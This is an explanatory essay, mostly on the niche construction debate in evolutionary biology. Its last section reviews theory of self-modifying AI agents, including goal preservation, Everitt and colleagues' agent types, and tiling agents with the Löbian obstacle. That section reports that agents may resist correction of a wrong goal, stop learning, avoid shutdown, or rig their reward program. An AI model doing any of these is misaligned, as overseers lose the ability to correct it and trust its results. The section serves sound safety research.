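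In generation 1, *R* = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The fitnesses are 1.06 for *AA*, 1.12 for *Aa* and 1.24 for *aa*, and the average is 1.135. The new frequency of *A* is therefore 0.5 × (0.53 + 0.56)/1.135, or about 0.480. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Generation | Proportion building (*x*) | Resource (*R*) | Frequency of *A* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.480 |
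| 3 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.596 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.610 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.615 |
| 13 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.612 |

Building eventually favours *A*, but with a time lag. *A* becomes rarer for three generations while everybody builds, because the resource is still scarce. An observer who checked the population after two generations would have concluded that building had not helped *A*. When building stops, *A* keeps spreading for two more generations because some of the resource remains, an effect biologists call momentum.

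The lag is longer when the resource is more durable. If 95 percent of the resource survived each generation and builders added 0.05 instead of 0.2, *R* would not pass 0.5 until generation 14.

The models also produce inertia, in which a population shows no noticeable response to selection for a number of generations. A population in a stable state may need stronger selection, or more time, to leave it. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman also warn that while the resource is still accumulating, a population may lose an allele it will need later. The equations include no process that would restore the allele once the resource was plentiful.

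In this example, building neither helps nor harms the builders. Someone who checked only whether the dam, or the soil, had helped the genes that made it would find no effect, even though *A* had risen from half of all copies to more than three-fifths.

### Against the outside pressure

The resource can also outweigh other kinds of selection. Suppose the climate alone would give *AA* a fitness of 1.1, *Aa* 1 and *aa* 0.9, so that *A* would take over. If the builders deplete the resource almost to nothing, with ε still 0.3, the fitnesses become about 1.1, 1 and 1.2. Then *a* takes over if *A* starts below roughly two-thirds of all copies, even though the climate favours *A*. Under other conditions in the models, the resource preserves both alleles in a population that would otherwise have lost one, or eliminates one where both would have survived.

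Human habits can have such effects too. In West Africa, yam growers cut clearings in the rainforest. Rain collected in pools in the clearings, mosquitoes bred there, and malaria became more common. The sickle-cell allele then spread because one copy protects against malaria, even though two copies cause a serious disease. Laland and colleagues note that simply comparing yam growing with the allele's frequency might not reveal the connection, because the amount of standing water also depends on rainfall. Understanding the effect therefore requires measuring the standing water.

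When habits are passed on culturally, children may prefer one parent's habit to the other's. In the 2001 model, a habit that raises fitness from 0.9 to 1.1 still dies out if only a quarter of the children of mixed couples adopt it. A weak preference can be more damaging than a strong one because it changes the habit slowly, so selection pushes the second gene in one direction for many generations before it reverses. By then an allele may be down to fewer than one copy in ten million, and a small population would probably have lost it.

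### The neglected process

The 2003 book *Niche Construction: The Neglected Process in Evolution* combined these models with hundreds of pages of examples and proposals for tests. Odling-Smee and colleagues argue that biologists should regard niche construction as "a second major participant in evolution", after natural selection, and that evolutionary theory needs reformulating to include it. Manning and Godfray (2004), reviewing the book in *Niche Markets*, called these claims "bold".

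The biologists George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky had thought that animals other than humans affected their surroundings too weakly or too briefly to matter. The book argues that selection acts locally, where even a small animal can make a large difference, and that small effects accumulate. Photosynthesising organisms, most of them microscopic, took billions of years to give the atmosphere its 21 percent oxygen, and much of later life evolved to breathe it.

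A harder objection is that natural selection produced the beaver's urge to build, so niche construction is only one of selection's results. Odling-Smee and colleagues answer that earlier organisms had already shaped the environment in which that urge evolved, and that even earlier organisms had shaped the environment before that. However far back we trace this sequence, selection was acting on organisms that had already altered their surroundings. This is a good reason not to treat the environment as the sole original cause, but it does not settle whether niche construction is a process in its own right, which critics later denied.

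The models show that niche construction could redirect evolution, but not how often it has. As late as 2016, Laland, Matthews and Feldman acknowledged that for many of the book's examples, including many nests and burrows, nobody had yet shown that the building had affected the evolution of the builder or any other species. The book concedes that biologists are unlikely to accept its revisions until someone produces data that the revised theory fits better than the conventional one does.

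## From 2004: the dispute over whether niche construction is a separate cause of evolution

Critics disputed the claim that niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right, though hardly anyone denied that a population's building could redirect its own evolution. If the critics are right, a beaver's dam affects evolution as a change in the weather does, only by altering what selection favours. If the advocates are right, an account of evolution that treats the builders' activity as background is missing one of the causes.

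### Dawkins's objection

Richard Dawkins objected first to the phrase "niche construction". In *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended* (2004), a reply to Laland and two other biologists, he distinguished adaptations, such as the beaver's dam, from side effects. Small creatures may live in the puddles that form in a deer's hoofprints, but no gene for deeper hoofprints spread because of those puddles. Dawkins accepted the word "construction" for cases like the dam, which he regarded as a special case of organisms changing their niches. He thought the broader use was so misleading that biologists should drop the phrase "forthwith".

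*Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page on a website about niche construction, also cites him for the view that niche construction is only one of the results of selection, an objection that advocates had tried to answer in their 2003 book. This summary comes from his opponents, but many biologists would accept the argument.

The argument is weakest for side effects. In some models that Laland and colleagues describe, a habit spreads even though it doesn't benefit the animals that have it. Suppose that digging loosens the soil and that loose soil favours long claws. Long claws will spread first where there are diggers, so the animals that have them will mostly be diggers too, and selection for long claws will also spread digging. Dawkins could reply that selection on claws still explains the spread of digging, and later critics made that reply central.

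### Four processes, or five?

Most published commentary on the theory came from its advocates, so Laland wrote an article with four sceptics, Thomas Scott-Phillips, David Shuker, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips et al., 2014) states each side's case on every point and records where they still disagree.

The sceptics use a common textbook definition of evolution as a change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population from one generation to the next. Four processes produce such changes. Mutation and migration bring in new variants, and natural selection and genetic drift (the effect of chance on who reproduces) make variants more or less common. A beaver that floods a valley creates no new version of any gene, and the flood changes the frequencies of existing versions only if some beavers then leave more offspring than others, which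 is selection or drift. An earthquake that blocked the same stream could have the same effect, and biologists don't count earthquakes as an evolutionary process. The sceptics therefore call it a category error to add niche construction to the list, because that confuses a process with something that triggers it.

This argument is hard to fault given the definition, but Laland rejects the definition. He agrees that it is useful to distinguish processes that change gene frequencies directly from factors that play other roles, but he would count anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution as an evolutionary process. He also takes evolution to be change in whatever a population passes on, including the lake as well as the genes. The joint article describes the sceptics' usage as probably that of the majority and Laland's as that of a sizable minority.

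Laland also claims that niche construction differs from earthquakes and weather in ways that affect how populations evolve, so biologists can't settle the dispute just by agreeing to use two different words. The two sides test this claim using the history of milk.

### Two accounts of milk

Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but many people lose the ability after weaning. Adults who keep it are most common in populations with a long history of dairy farming.

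On the sceptics' account, dairy farming put more milk into the diet. Adults who carried a genetic variant for digesting it then had more surviving children than other adults, and the variant spread. Farming linked the variant to reproductive success, as a new climate might link thick hair to reproductive success, and natural selection acted on that link. The sceptics add that biologists had long studied such cases. In an African butterfly, for example, a bacterium that kills males became so common that females began to gather in groups and compete for mates, and biologists didn't need a new theory of evolution to explain it.

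Laland accepts each of these steps but calls the account impoverished, because it treats farming as a background condition. He gives three reasons why farming is unlike a change in climate. First, farmers act on information about what they need, so they produce surroundings that would not otherwise exist, such as a valley full of tame cattle. Second, the amount of milk depends on what people do in each generation, whereas the climate would have changed without them. Third, farming began for cultural reasons. There is no gene for dairy farming, so earlier selection for such a gene cannot explain why selection for digesting milk began.

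A small calculation shows what the dependence on people's own behaviour can do. Let *p* be the frequency of the variant and *s* the advantage it gives. If, for simplicity, each person carries one copy of the gene, the frequency in the next generation is

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *ps*)

Suppose that one person in ten has the variant at first and that *s* is 0.05. If the supply of milk never changes, *s* stays the same, and more than half the population has the variant by generation 46. Now suppose that as more people can drink milk, they keep more cattle, so that *s* is always half of *p*. The advantage still starts at 0.05 but grows as the variant spreads, and more than half the population has it by generation 23.

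Laland can point out that anyone who treated farming as a fixed feature of the landscape would have got the date wrong by a factor of two, but the sceptics can reply that the same textbook equation for natural selection gave both dates. Biologists have known since the earliest mathematical models of selection that a variant's advantage may depend on how common it is.

The two sides also disagree about what the history of research on milk proves. Laland says that biologists who used the standard account long favoured the hypothesis that the variants spread before dairy farming did. Researchers sympathetic to his approach then established that farming came first. The sceptics answer that a false hypothesis does not discredit the framework behind it, particularly when the same framework can explain the corrected facts. They say that advocates of niche construction would have to predict something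 standard theory could not explain to justify their larger claims, and they doubt that anyone can.

That test is hard to pass because standard theory lets the modeller choose which variants do better in which conditions, so it can accommodate almost any pattern of gene frequencies after the fact. Laland replies that other valuable ideas would fail it too. For example, biologists could have derived the predictions of kin selection, the theory that explains why animals help their relatives, from what they already had. He is right that an idea can be valuable because it leads people to study the right things, but that does not establish that niche construction is a separate cause of evolution.

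### Does building favour the builder?

The most nearly factual disagreement is about adaptation, the close fit between organisms and their surroundings. Sceptics argue that only natural selection explains it, because selection preserves helpful traits and removes harmful ones. They see no similar filter on niche construction. Parasites competing inside a host, for instance, may extract so much from it that they kill it sooner than they otherwise would. If some changes help and others harm, with no overall tendency either way, niche construction cannot explain adaptation.

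Laland answers that animals could not survive if they changed their surroundings at random. To build a nest, a bird has to tell twigs from stones. If the information it relies on usually led to bad nests, selection would eliminate that information, or the bird would learn better. He therefore expects niche construction to help the builder on average in the short term. He doesn't claim this for the long term, because the effects can accumulate over many generations and do harm.

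This reply partly concedes the sceptics' point, because when natural selection removes the bad builders, it still determines which ways of building persist. Laland's case is better where learning determines this. People fit cold climates partly because they build houses, and even if the ability to learn to build is a genetic adaptation, the particular design of a house is not. Natural selection may therefore explain why people can learn without explaining why the houses in one valley have steep roofs.

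Laland's argument also doesn't apply to everything his definition includes. Advocates count any change an organism makes to its own niche or another organism's as niche construction, including the warm, moist air around a mammal's body and the chemicals its corpse releases into the soil. They chose such a broad definition because effects that look trivial, like seabird droppings that turn island shrub into grassland, can be important. But a corpse doesn't act on information about what it needs, as birds and farmers do, so Laland can't use that guidance as a reason for treating all niche construction as a process. The sceptics add that if the term covers nearly everything an organism does, it is odd to claim that evolutionary biologists have not studied it much. Their examples of such studies include work on sexual selection, in which females' preferences determine which males succeed.

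Laland and colleagues later set out a narrower test, which they credit to Blake Matthews and others. Niche construction requires an organism to significantly change its environment in a way that alters selection on itself or another organism. Evolution by niche construction also requires that some population has evolved in response. This is a better basis for research than the broad definition because biologists can check whether that response occurred.

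### The exchange of 2017

Manan Gupta and four other Indian biologists were less patient than the sceptics of 2014. In *Niche construction in evolutionary theory* (2017), they argued that the theory's advocates had repeated exaggerated claims until other scientists accepted them. They called this "academic niche construction" and saw it as a "post-truth tendency" within science. Jerry Coyne (2017), on the blog *Why Evolution Is True*, agreed with most of the paper but found the last phrase "a bit mean".

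Their scientific argument resembles the one about the four processes. They wrote that niche construction affects how selection acts in a particular case, so it modifies a process and is not another process itself. They also argued that a model in which one gene changes the surroundings, and the surroundings change the value of a second gene, is a version of epistasis. Geneticists had long studied epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on another. In Coyne's summary, the niche construction models add a possible time lag. The paper also cites older experiments that nobody at the time had called niche construction. Researchers crowded fruit-fly larvae into vials, where the larvae fouled their own food. Two types evolved, one that developed fast enough to get out early and another that was slower but could tolerate the waste.

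In *Why Gupta et al.'s critique of niche construction theory is off target*, Feldman, Odling-Smee and Laland (2017) replied that they had never said biologists neglected the phenomenon. Their 2003 book spends 65 pages on examples, some from the nineteenth century. By "the neglected process" they meant that biologists had not recognised niche construction as an evolutionary process. They estimated that 30 to 40 mathematical papers draw on their theory, and thought it fair to call that literature "extensive". They granted that their models use standard methods and that some results were predictable, but said the theory would be valuable without any models because it draws attention to what organisms do. They considered the more than a thousand articles on niche construction, in fields from archaeology to the study of language, good evidence of the theory's value, and said the critics' paper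 "should never have been published".

Gupta, Prasad and colleagues called that last remark a plea for censorship in *Feldman et al. do protest too much, we think* (2017). They complained that Feldman and colleagues, when asked, had named no major insight from the models that was not already obvious from older ones. They also said that no one had answered their objection to calling niche construction a process on a par with selection.

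Feldman and colleagues argue that niche construction is a separate cause because organisms reliably push their surroundings into particular states and so steer selection along particular paths. But they give this reason in one sentence, then defend the theory mainly by pointing to how many people have found it useful. A thousand articles can show that the theory is fruitful without showing that niche construction is a separate cause of evolution.

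Despite their hostile tone, Gupta and colleagues say that they do not object to niche construction's role in evolution, and that biologists recognised it "as a causal process in evolution for decades" before it had a name. If so, both camps agree that it is a cause, but they disagree about whether the cause is new, how often it matters, and whether it belongs in the same category as selection.

### Measuring the difference

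In 2020, Andrew Clark, Laland, Odling-Smee and two co-authors measured whether selection works differently in surroundings that organisms have made, a measurement neither side had offered in 2017. Their paper, *Niche construction affects the variability and strength of natural selection*, is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies.

Clark and colleagues combined selection gradients, which measure how steeply reproductive success rises or falls as a trait increases. The gradient for bill length in birds, for example, is large and positive if birds with longer bills leave many more young, and zero if bill length makes no difference. They sorted the gradients by the source of the selection. Nests, burrows and food that the animals had chosen counted as constructed sources, while features such as the weather did not. They reasoned that a burrow stays at a fairly even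 temperature whatever happens outside, so selection from constructed surroundings should be weaker and vary less from year to year and from place to place.

The analysis used 1,045 selection gradients from studies that covered more than one period, 257 from studies that covered more than one place, and a pooled set of 1,230 for comparing strength. Selection from constructed sources was clearly weaker and varied less over time than selection from other sources. The evidence that it varied less between places was not as good.

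This is the most direct evidence for Laland's comparison with the weather, since constructed surroundings do seem to act on organisms more steadily than the weather does. But researchers had not randomly assigned animals to built and unbuilt surroundings, so the studies may differ in other ways, such as the species and traits that interested the researchers. Counting chosen food as constructed makes the category broad, although the result held up under other definitions. Two of the people who did the sorting were also leading advocates of the theory. A gradient measures selection at one time, not whether the population later evolved. A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that burrows weaken selection because selection favoured animals that dug good burrows.

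### A causal model with a split verdict

In *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution*, Edelaar, Otsuka and Luque (2022) try to make progress by drawing the causes as a causal model. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if changing the first would change the second.

They show why the arrows matter with the breeder's equation, a standard formula for predicting evolution:

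*R* = *h*²*S*

In the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, *R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S* is the parents' average, weighted by how many young each has, minus the average of the whole population. *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences. Birds that lay early in the season tend to raise more young, and laying date is partly heritable, so the equation predicts that birds will evolve to lay earlier, but often they do not. Birds in good surroundings are in better condition, which makes them both lay earlier and raise more young. Laying early does not itself cause them to raise more young, so selection for it has no effect, and the prediction fails because it is based on the wrong causes.

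The sceptics and Laland mostly discuss how niche construction changes *S*, but Fogarty and Wade (2022), in *Niche construction in quantitative traits*, argue that it can change *h*² as well. Suppose that genetic differences account for 4 units of the variation in body length and differences in upbringing for 6, so that *h*² is 0.4. With an *S* of 5 millimetres, the next generation is 2 millimetres longer. If the animals begin to raise their young in burrows, which are all about equally warm, the variation due to upbringing might fall from 6 units to 4. Then *h*² is 0.5, and the same selection adds 2.5 millimetres. In Fogarty and Wade's models, effects of this general kind considerably alter how fast a trait changes, and more so when they carry over between generations. The sceptics would point out that *R* is still zero whenever *S* is zero, so in this equation niche construction can speed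 up or slow down the response to selection but can't replace selection.

Edelaar and colleagues think there is a case in which it can. They start from the idea that an organism does well when its traits match its surroundings. It can improve the match by changing itself, for example by growing a thicker coat, or by changing its surroundings, for example by building a shelter or moving somewhere warmer. They therefore treat the parts of the surroundings that an organism has altered as more of its traits, and let each trait respond to the others. For example, a large bird needs a large nest, so whether a bigger nest is an improvement depends on the bird's size.

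An improvement in one generation is not yet evolution, because it has to reach the next. Here they use the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*wd*)/*W*

Here *z* is a parent's value for the trait, *w* is its number of offspring and *W* is the average number. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring, and this part of the equation represents selection. In the other part, *d* is the difference between a parent's value and its offspring's average, and E means the average over all parents. Biologists often assume that this second part is zero.

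Suppose that a population of animals lives in burrows that average 50 centimetres deep. The winters turn colder, and every animal digs 10 centimetres deeper, which keeps it warmer. Each leaves its burrow to two offspring. Because all the animals have the same number of offspring, the covariance is zero. But *d* is 10 for every parent, so the second part of the equation comes to (2 × 10)/2, or 10 centimetres. The next generation has better burrows without any selection between these animals.

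Deeper burrows may make thin fur an advantage, but the animals' average fur thickness will not fall until those with thin fur leave more young than the others. For fur, digging has only changed what selection favours, as the sceptics say. And if each young animal had to dig its own burrow from the surface, with no more reason to dig deeply than its parents had, the deeper burrows would not last even as a trait.

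Edelaar and colleagues therefore conclude that niche construction is an evolutionary process when the constructed trait is a response that offspring inherit by some route other than genes, and only for that trait. For the organism's other traits, it is a cause of selection. By the same reasoning, dairy farming evolved partly because children inherited herds and skills from their parents, while the genetic variant for digesting milk spread by natural selection.

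This verdict fits the examples better than either side's did in 2014, and it lets the question be answered one trait at a time. To accept it, sceptics who define evolution as a change in gene frequencies have to count deeper burrows as evolution even without such a change. Advocates have to concede that the sceptics are right about their favourite examples, in which a lake changes a beaver's tail or milk changes a human gene.

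### What more evidence could settle

More data would not settle much of the dispute. Whether niche construction is a "process" depends on whether the word covers only what changes gene frequencies directly or also what steers those changes. Uller and Helantera (2017) trace the disagreement to what each side wants to explain. Advocates use the concept to include how organisms live in the explanation of how they evolve. Biologists who use the standard genetic description can accept the same concept and still treat natural selection as the whole explanation. Even in 2014, Laland and the sceptics agreed that their accounts of milk differed more in style than in their predictions.

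Evidence could help resolve other parts of the dispute. Laland and colleagues suggest that populations may adapt faster to conditions they can modify than to conditions they cannot, and that biologists could test this in nature or in computer simulations. They also expect unrelated species that build similar things to evolve in similar ways, since a nest tends to create selection for defending and maintaining it. In one experiment they describe, adult fish changed their ecosystem in ways that affected which young fish did best in a later generation. Results like these can show how often niche construction matters and how large its effects are. If the effects were rare or small, the claim that niche construction ranks second only to selection would seem greatly exaggerated.

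Advocates still hold their original position, which Odling-Smee restated in the title of his 2024 book, *Niche Construction: How Life Contributes to Its Own Evolution*. Critics still object that older ideas, such as arms races and coevolution, already contain the theory's insights. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a recent paper on human evolution, mentions that objection but does not answer it. Its explanation requires a species that keeps changing the resources it depends on, so that the same problem returns in a harder form. For this, it needs only the point both sides accept, that the selection a species faces depends partly on what its ancestors did.

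## 2007 to 2016: when an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals

Unlike a beaver, which cannot work out what its dam will do to its descendants, an agent that can edit its own code can try to predict how it will behave after an edit and compare that with what it wants now. Between 2007 and 2016, computer scientists worked out when this comparison protects an agent's goals and when it fails. Their account is exact, but it mostly covers agents that know in advance which of their actions will change them.

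### The argument for keeping a goal

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2007) must prove that each rewrite is beneficial before making it. If its goal is to win at chess, it can change that goal only after proving that it will win more games with a different one. Such a proof will seldom exist, so the goal is fairly safe even though no rule forbids changing it.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claims that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His reason is the same as Gandhi's for refusing the pill: an agent that comes to want something else will probably do less for what it wants now. Omohundro calls goal protection a drive because it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to call such behaviors unintended actions, which seems apt for something an agent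 does because it has calculated that doing so will help achieve its goals.

An agent that protects its goals also has to know what they are. In his AGI-08 talk, Omohundro imagines asking the chess player to play checkers as well. It must then decide how many checkers wins a chess win is worth. He expects self-improving systems to want to settle such questions by combining their goals into a single utility function.

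Even with a clear goal, the argument assumes that the agent foresees how a rewrite will change its behaviour and scores that future by its current utility function, not the one it will have afterwards. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 what happens to agents that fail to do one or the other.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action combines an act on the world with a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function. An agent that wants to stay unchanged chooses its current one. Changing the utility function usually amounts to changing the policy, because the agent will then follow whatever policy is best for the new function.

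Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's power in their model, letting it make any rewrite at any time. They reason that if even this agent leaves its goals alone, one with fewer opportunities to rewrite itself will too. This reasoning holds if the weaker agent differs only in how much it can rewrite itself, but it may also foresee less.

To choose between actions, the agent needs a value for each. Let *h*′ be the history one step from now, *u* and π the agent's present utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ the ones that the action would install. E means the average over the observations that might come next, and γ is the discount. The value *Q* of an action can then take three forms:

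Hedonistic: *Q* = E[*u*′(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]

Ignorant: *Q* = E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π)]

Realistic: *Q* = E[*u*(*h*′) + γ*V*(*h*′, π′)]

*V*(*h*′, π) is the value, calculated the same way, of following policy π from *h*′. The formulas differ only in where the primes appear. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if the rewrite had never happened. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its moves from the policy it will have.

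This makes a large difference for the chess agent, which can send a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose each step is one game, a win has a utility of 1, and the agent will win 60 percent of its games if it keeps its goal. If it replaces the goal with "always 1", it will stop trying and win 10 percent. If γ is 0.9 and we count only the steps after the rewrite, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, so a win rate of 0.6 is worth 6 and a win rate of 0.1 is worth 1.

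| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command, the realistic agent doesn't, and the ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either course.

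### What the theorems prove

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent, and Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic one. No utility function in the model can give more than 1 at any step, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example. A policy that always installs the utility function "always 1" reaches that limit whatever happens on the board, so it is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. The theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts its future moves, because it will score lost games as highly as wins.

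After the rewrite, such an agent has no reason to play chess. It may care only about staying switched on and preventing anyone from restoring the old function, which could make it hard to stop. Or it may not mind being shut down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which to expect.

By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in that, after a certain history, they make the same chess move but install different successors. The agent predicts all its later moves from its present policy, so the choice of successor doesn't affect the value it calculates. It may therefore install a terrible successor or damage its own circuits, because it has no reason not to. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers typically get an ignorant agent when they build an agent on the assumption that its actions can never affect the agent itself.

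Theorem 16 gives a reassuring result for an agent whose initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function. At every later step, whatever rewrites the agent has made, its action is as good by its *original* utility function as the action its original policy would have taken.

The proof goes one step at a time. The first action is optimal by assumption. Now suppose that the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to install a successor that would play badly after some reply from its opponent. It could instead make the same chess move and install its original policy, which would do at least as well after every reply and strictly better after this one. In the model, the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the difference always counts. If the reply has a probability of one in a thousand and the bad play would lose 2 units of value, installing the successor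 lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.001 × 2, or 0.0018. Even this small loss means that installing the successor was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

In 2012, Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. His result allows other optimal policies to do so, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it holds even for ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

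The theorem allows some rewriting. A realistic agent may replace its code with different code that plays equally well. It may also install a successor that would play badly in games beginning with a move the agent never makes, because the guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. The successor could therefore play badly if someone else set up the board in a position the guarantee doesn't cover.

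Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since an agent that correctly predicts the results of every rewrite and judges them by its original goal won't make a rewrite that is bad for that goal. The theorems are useful because they show what goes wrong with the other two agents, which look sensible until they get access to their own code.

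If the designers of a realistic agent specified the wrong goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to stop learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since experiments usually lower its expected utility, and then be left with mistaken beliefs about the world. If an agent in a machine room stops experimenting, it may never learn which parts of the room affect it, which could undermine its efforts to protect its goals.

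### What the theorem leaves out

The proofs depend on a condition that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. The agent's utility functions and its beliefs about what it will observe must depend only on its acts in the world, not on which rewrites it has made. The condition is reasonable when nothing outside the agent can inspect it, but it rules out some ordinary situations. Suppose the chess agent's opponent can read the agent's source code and resigns nine games in ten to any player that does not care about winning. Replacing the goal is now worth 9 by the agent's original standard and keeping it only 6, so a realistic agent that wants to win would replace that goal.

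The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes through the second part of its action. Suppose a training program adjusts the agent's code every night using the archive of past games, and deleting the draws from that archive would turn the agent into a reckless player that wins four games in ten. The deletion is then worth 4. But the model treats it as an act on the world combined with a choice to keep the present policy. An agent that relied on the model would therefore value the deletion at 6, even though it would correctly value the same change to its policy if it made that change directly.

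The model does cover some things in the room. If the agent reads the archive when it plays, the old games are among its observations. An agent with accurate beliefs about what it will observe can then foresee that it will play worse without them, just as it foresees any other consequence of a move. The dangerous changes are those that alter the policy in a way the agent has not represented as a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues exclude rewrites by anyone but the agent, citing a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which the environment can change the agent.

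The last omission bears most directly on surroundings. In the paper's chess example, the agent's utility at each step is the reward that the chessboard program outputs. A realistic agent won't replace this utility function. But if the agent can alter the program to output a reward of 1 regardless of play, the original function will give it 1 at every step, for a total of 10, compared with 6 for playing honestly. The agent therefore alters the program and keeps its utility function.

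Theorem 16 does not support Omohundro's expectation that almost all systems would protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption" as well as their utility functions. Whether a realistic agent protects the measuring device depends on what its goal refers to. If its goal is to win games, it has good reason to guard the chessboard program, because a rigged report could mislead it, but if its goal is a high number in the report, it has reason to rig the program. This is partly why Everitt and colleagues prefer general utility functions to rewards, since a utility function can take account of how the agent got its reports.

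### Successors too clever to predict

A realistic agent has to know how well every possible successor would do. This is hard for a chess program building a stronger player. If it could predict each of the stronger player's moves, it could make those moves itself and would already be as strong. The program has to trust the new player on more general grounds, such as the player's goal and how it chooses moves.

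Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a 2013 draft on what they called tiling agents. An agent tiles if it approves of successors that share some feature of its design, and those successors approve of similar successors in turn, so that the feature repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor. In the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky describes the aim as a decision pattern that reproduces itself together with its goal. A central requirement in the draft is that a theory of tiling must allow for an agent that cannot tell in advance what its successor will do. Demski and colleagues call this requirement the Vingean Principle.

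One obvious way for an agent to trust its successors without predicting what they will do is by proof. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest case, in which all the agents reason from the same axioms. The original agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb gets in the way of such a proof, a difficulty that became known as the Löbian obstacle.

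### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent reasons in a formal system *T*, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and performs an act only if it can prove in *T* that the act is safe for its goal. This rule applies to building a successor just as it does to any other act. The parent wants to build a child that reasons in the same system and follows the same rule, but can search for proofs much faster.

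By reading the child's code, the parent can establish that the child will do something only if *T* proves it safe. To conclude that whatever the child does will be safe, the parent must also prove inside *T* that if *T* proves an act safe, then the act is safe, even for acts it has never examined. Löb's theorem shows that the parent usually can't prove this, although it relies on *T* all the time.

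The theorem is that, for any statement φ, if *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* can already prove φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ". Logicians can construct such sentences in any system strong enough for arithmetic. We assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" and reason inside *T* as follows.

Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Since *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then φ", *T* proves that statement too. *T* can also check its own proofs, so it proves that it proves *L*. From these two results, *T* proves φ, so φ is true by the assumption. This shows that if *T* proves *L*, then φ. That statement is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*. *T* can check this proof as well, so φ follows.

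Now let φ be "this act is safe". The parent can prove "if the child proves that this act is safe, then it is safe" only if the parent's own system, *T*, already proves that the act is safe. The parent therefore has to find a safety proof for everything the child might do, which removes the advantage of building a cleverer child. *T* also can't include a general axiom that everything *T* proves is true. One case of that axiom would be "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem *T* would then prove that 0 = 1.

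The parent can avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system than the child. If the parent uses *T*₁, which is *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, it can trust a child that reasons in *T*. But the child lacks that axiom, so it can trust only successors that use a still weaker system. An agent that began with a hundred layers of these axioms and replaced itself once a day would run out in a little over three months. Its goal would stay the same throughout, but it would steadily lose the ability to trust anything it built.

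A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a plainer account from 2013, suggested that an agent check only that each child demands a proof in *T* before acting and builds only children with the same restriction. The reader noted that no later agent could then improve on the logic of the first, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to improve itself.

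Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions. They extended their approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. They also extended it to probabilities and expected utility, though in a way Yudkowsky called very crude in his announcement. They left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow when it is not certain of anything, which is the main question for realistic agents. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), subtitled "reliable reasoning for self-improving agents".

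### Progress since 2015

One line of work still tries to base trust on proofs. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor proposes that a program should prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, a more modest claim than proving directly that its successor is safe. The program can verify from its successor's code that the successor will act only when it has a proof, without assuming that whatever *T* proves is true. Whoever runs the program still has to believe that proofs in *T* are reliable, but people already believe that. Payor notes that another forum user had suggested the idea 13 years earlier, and he expects the result to be brittle.

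Other researchers dropped the requirement that the agent be certain. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues proved theorems about such trust in 2025 for agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

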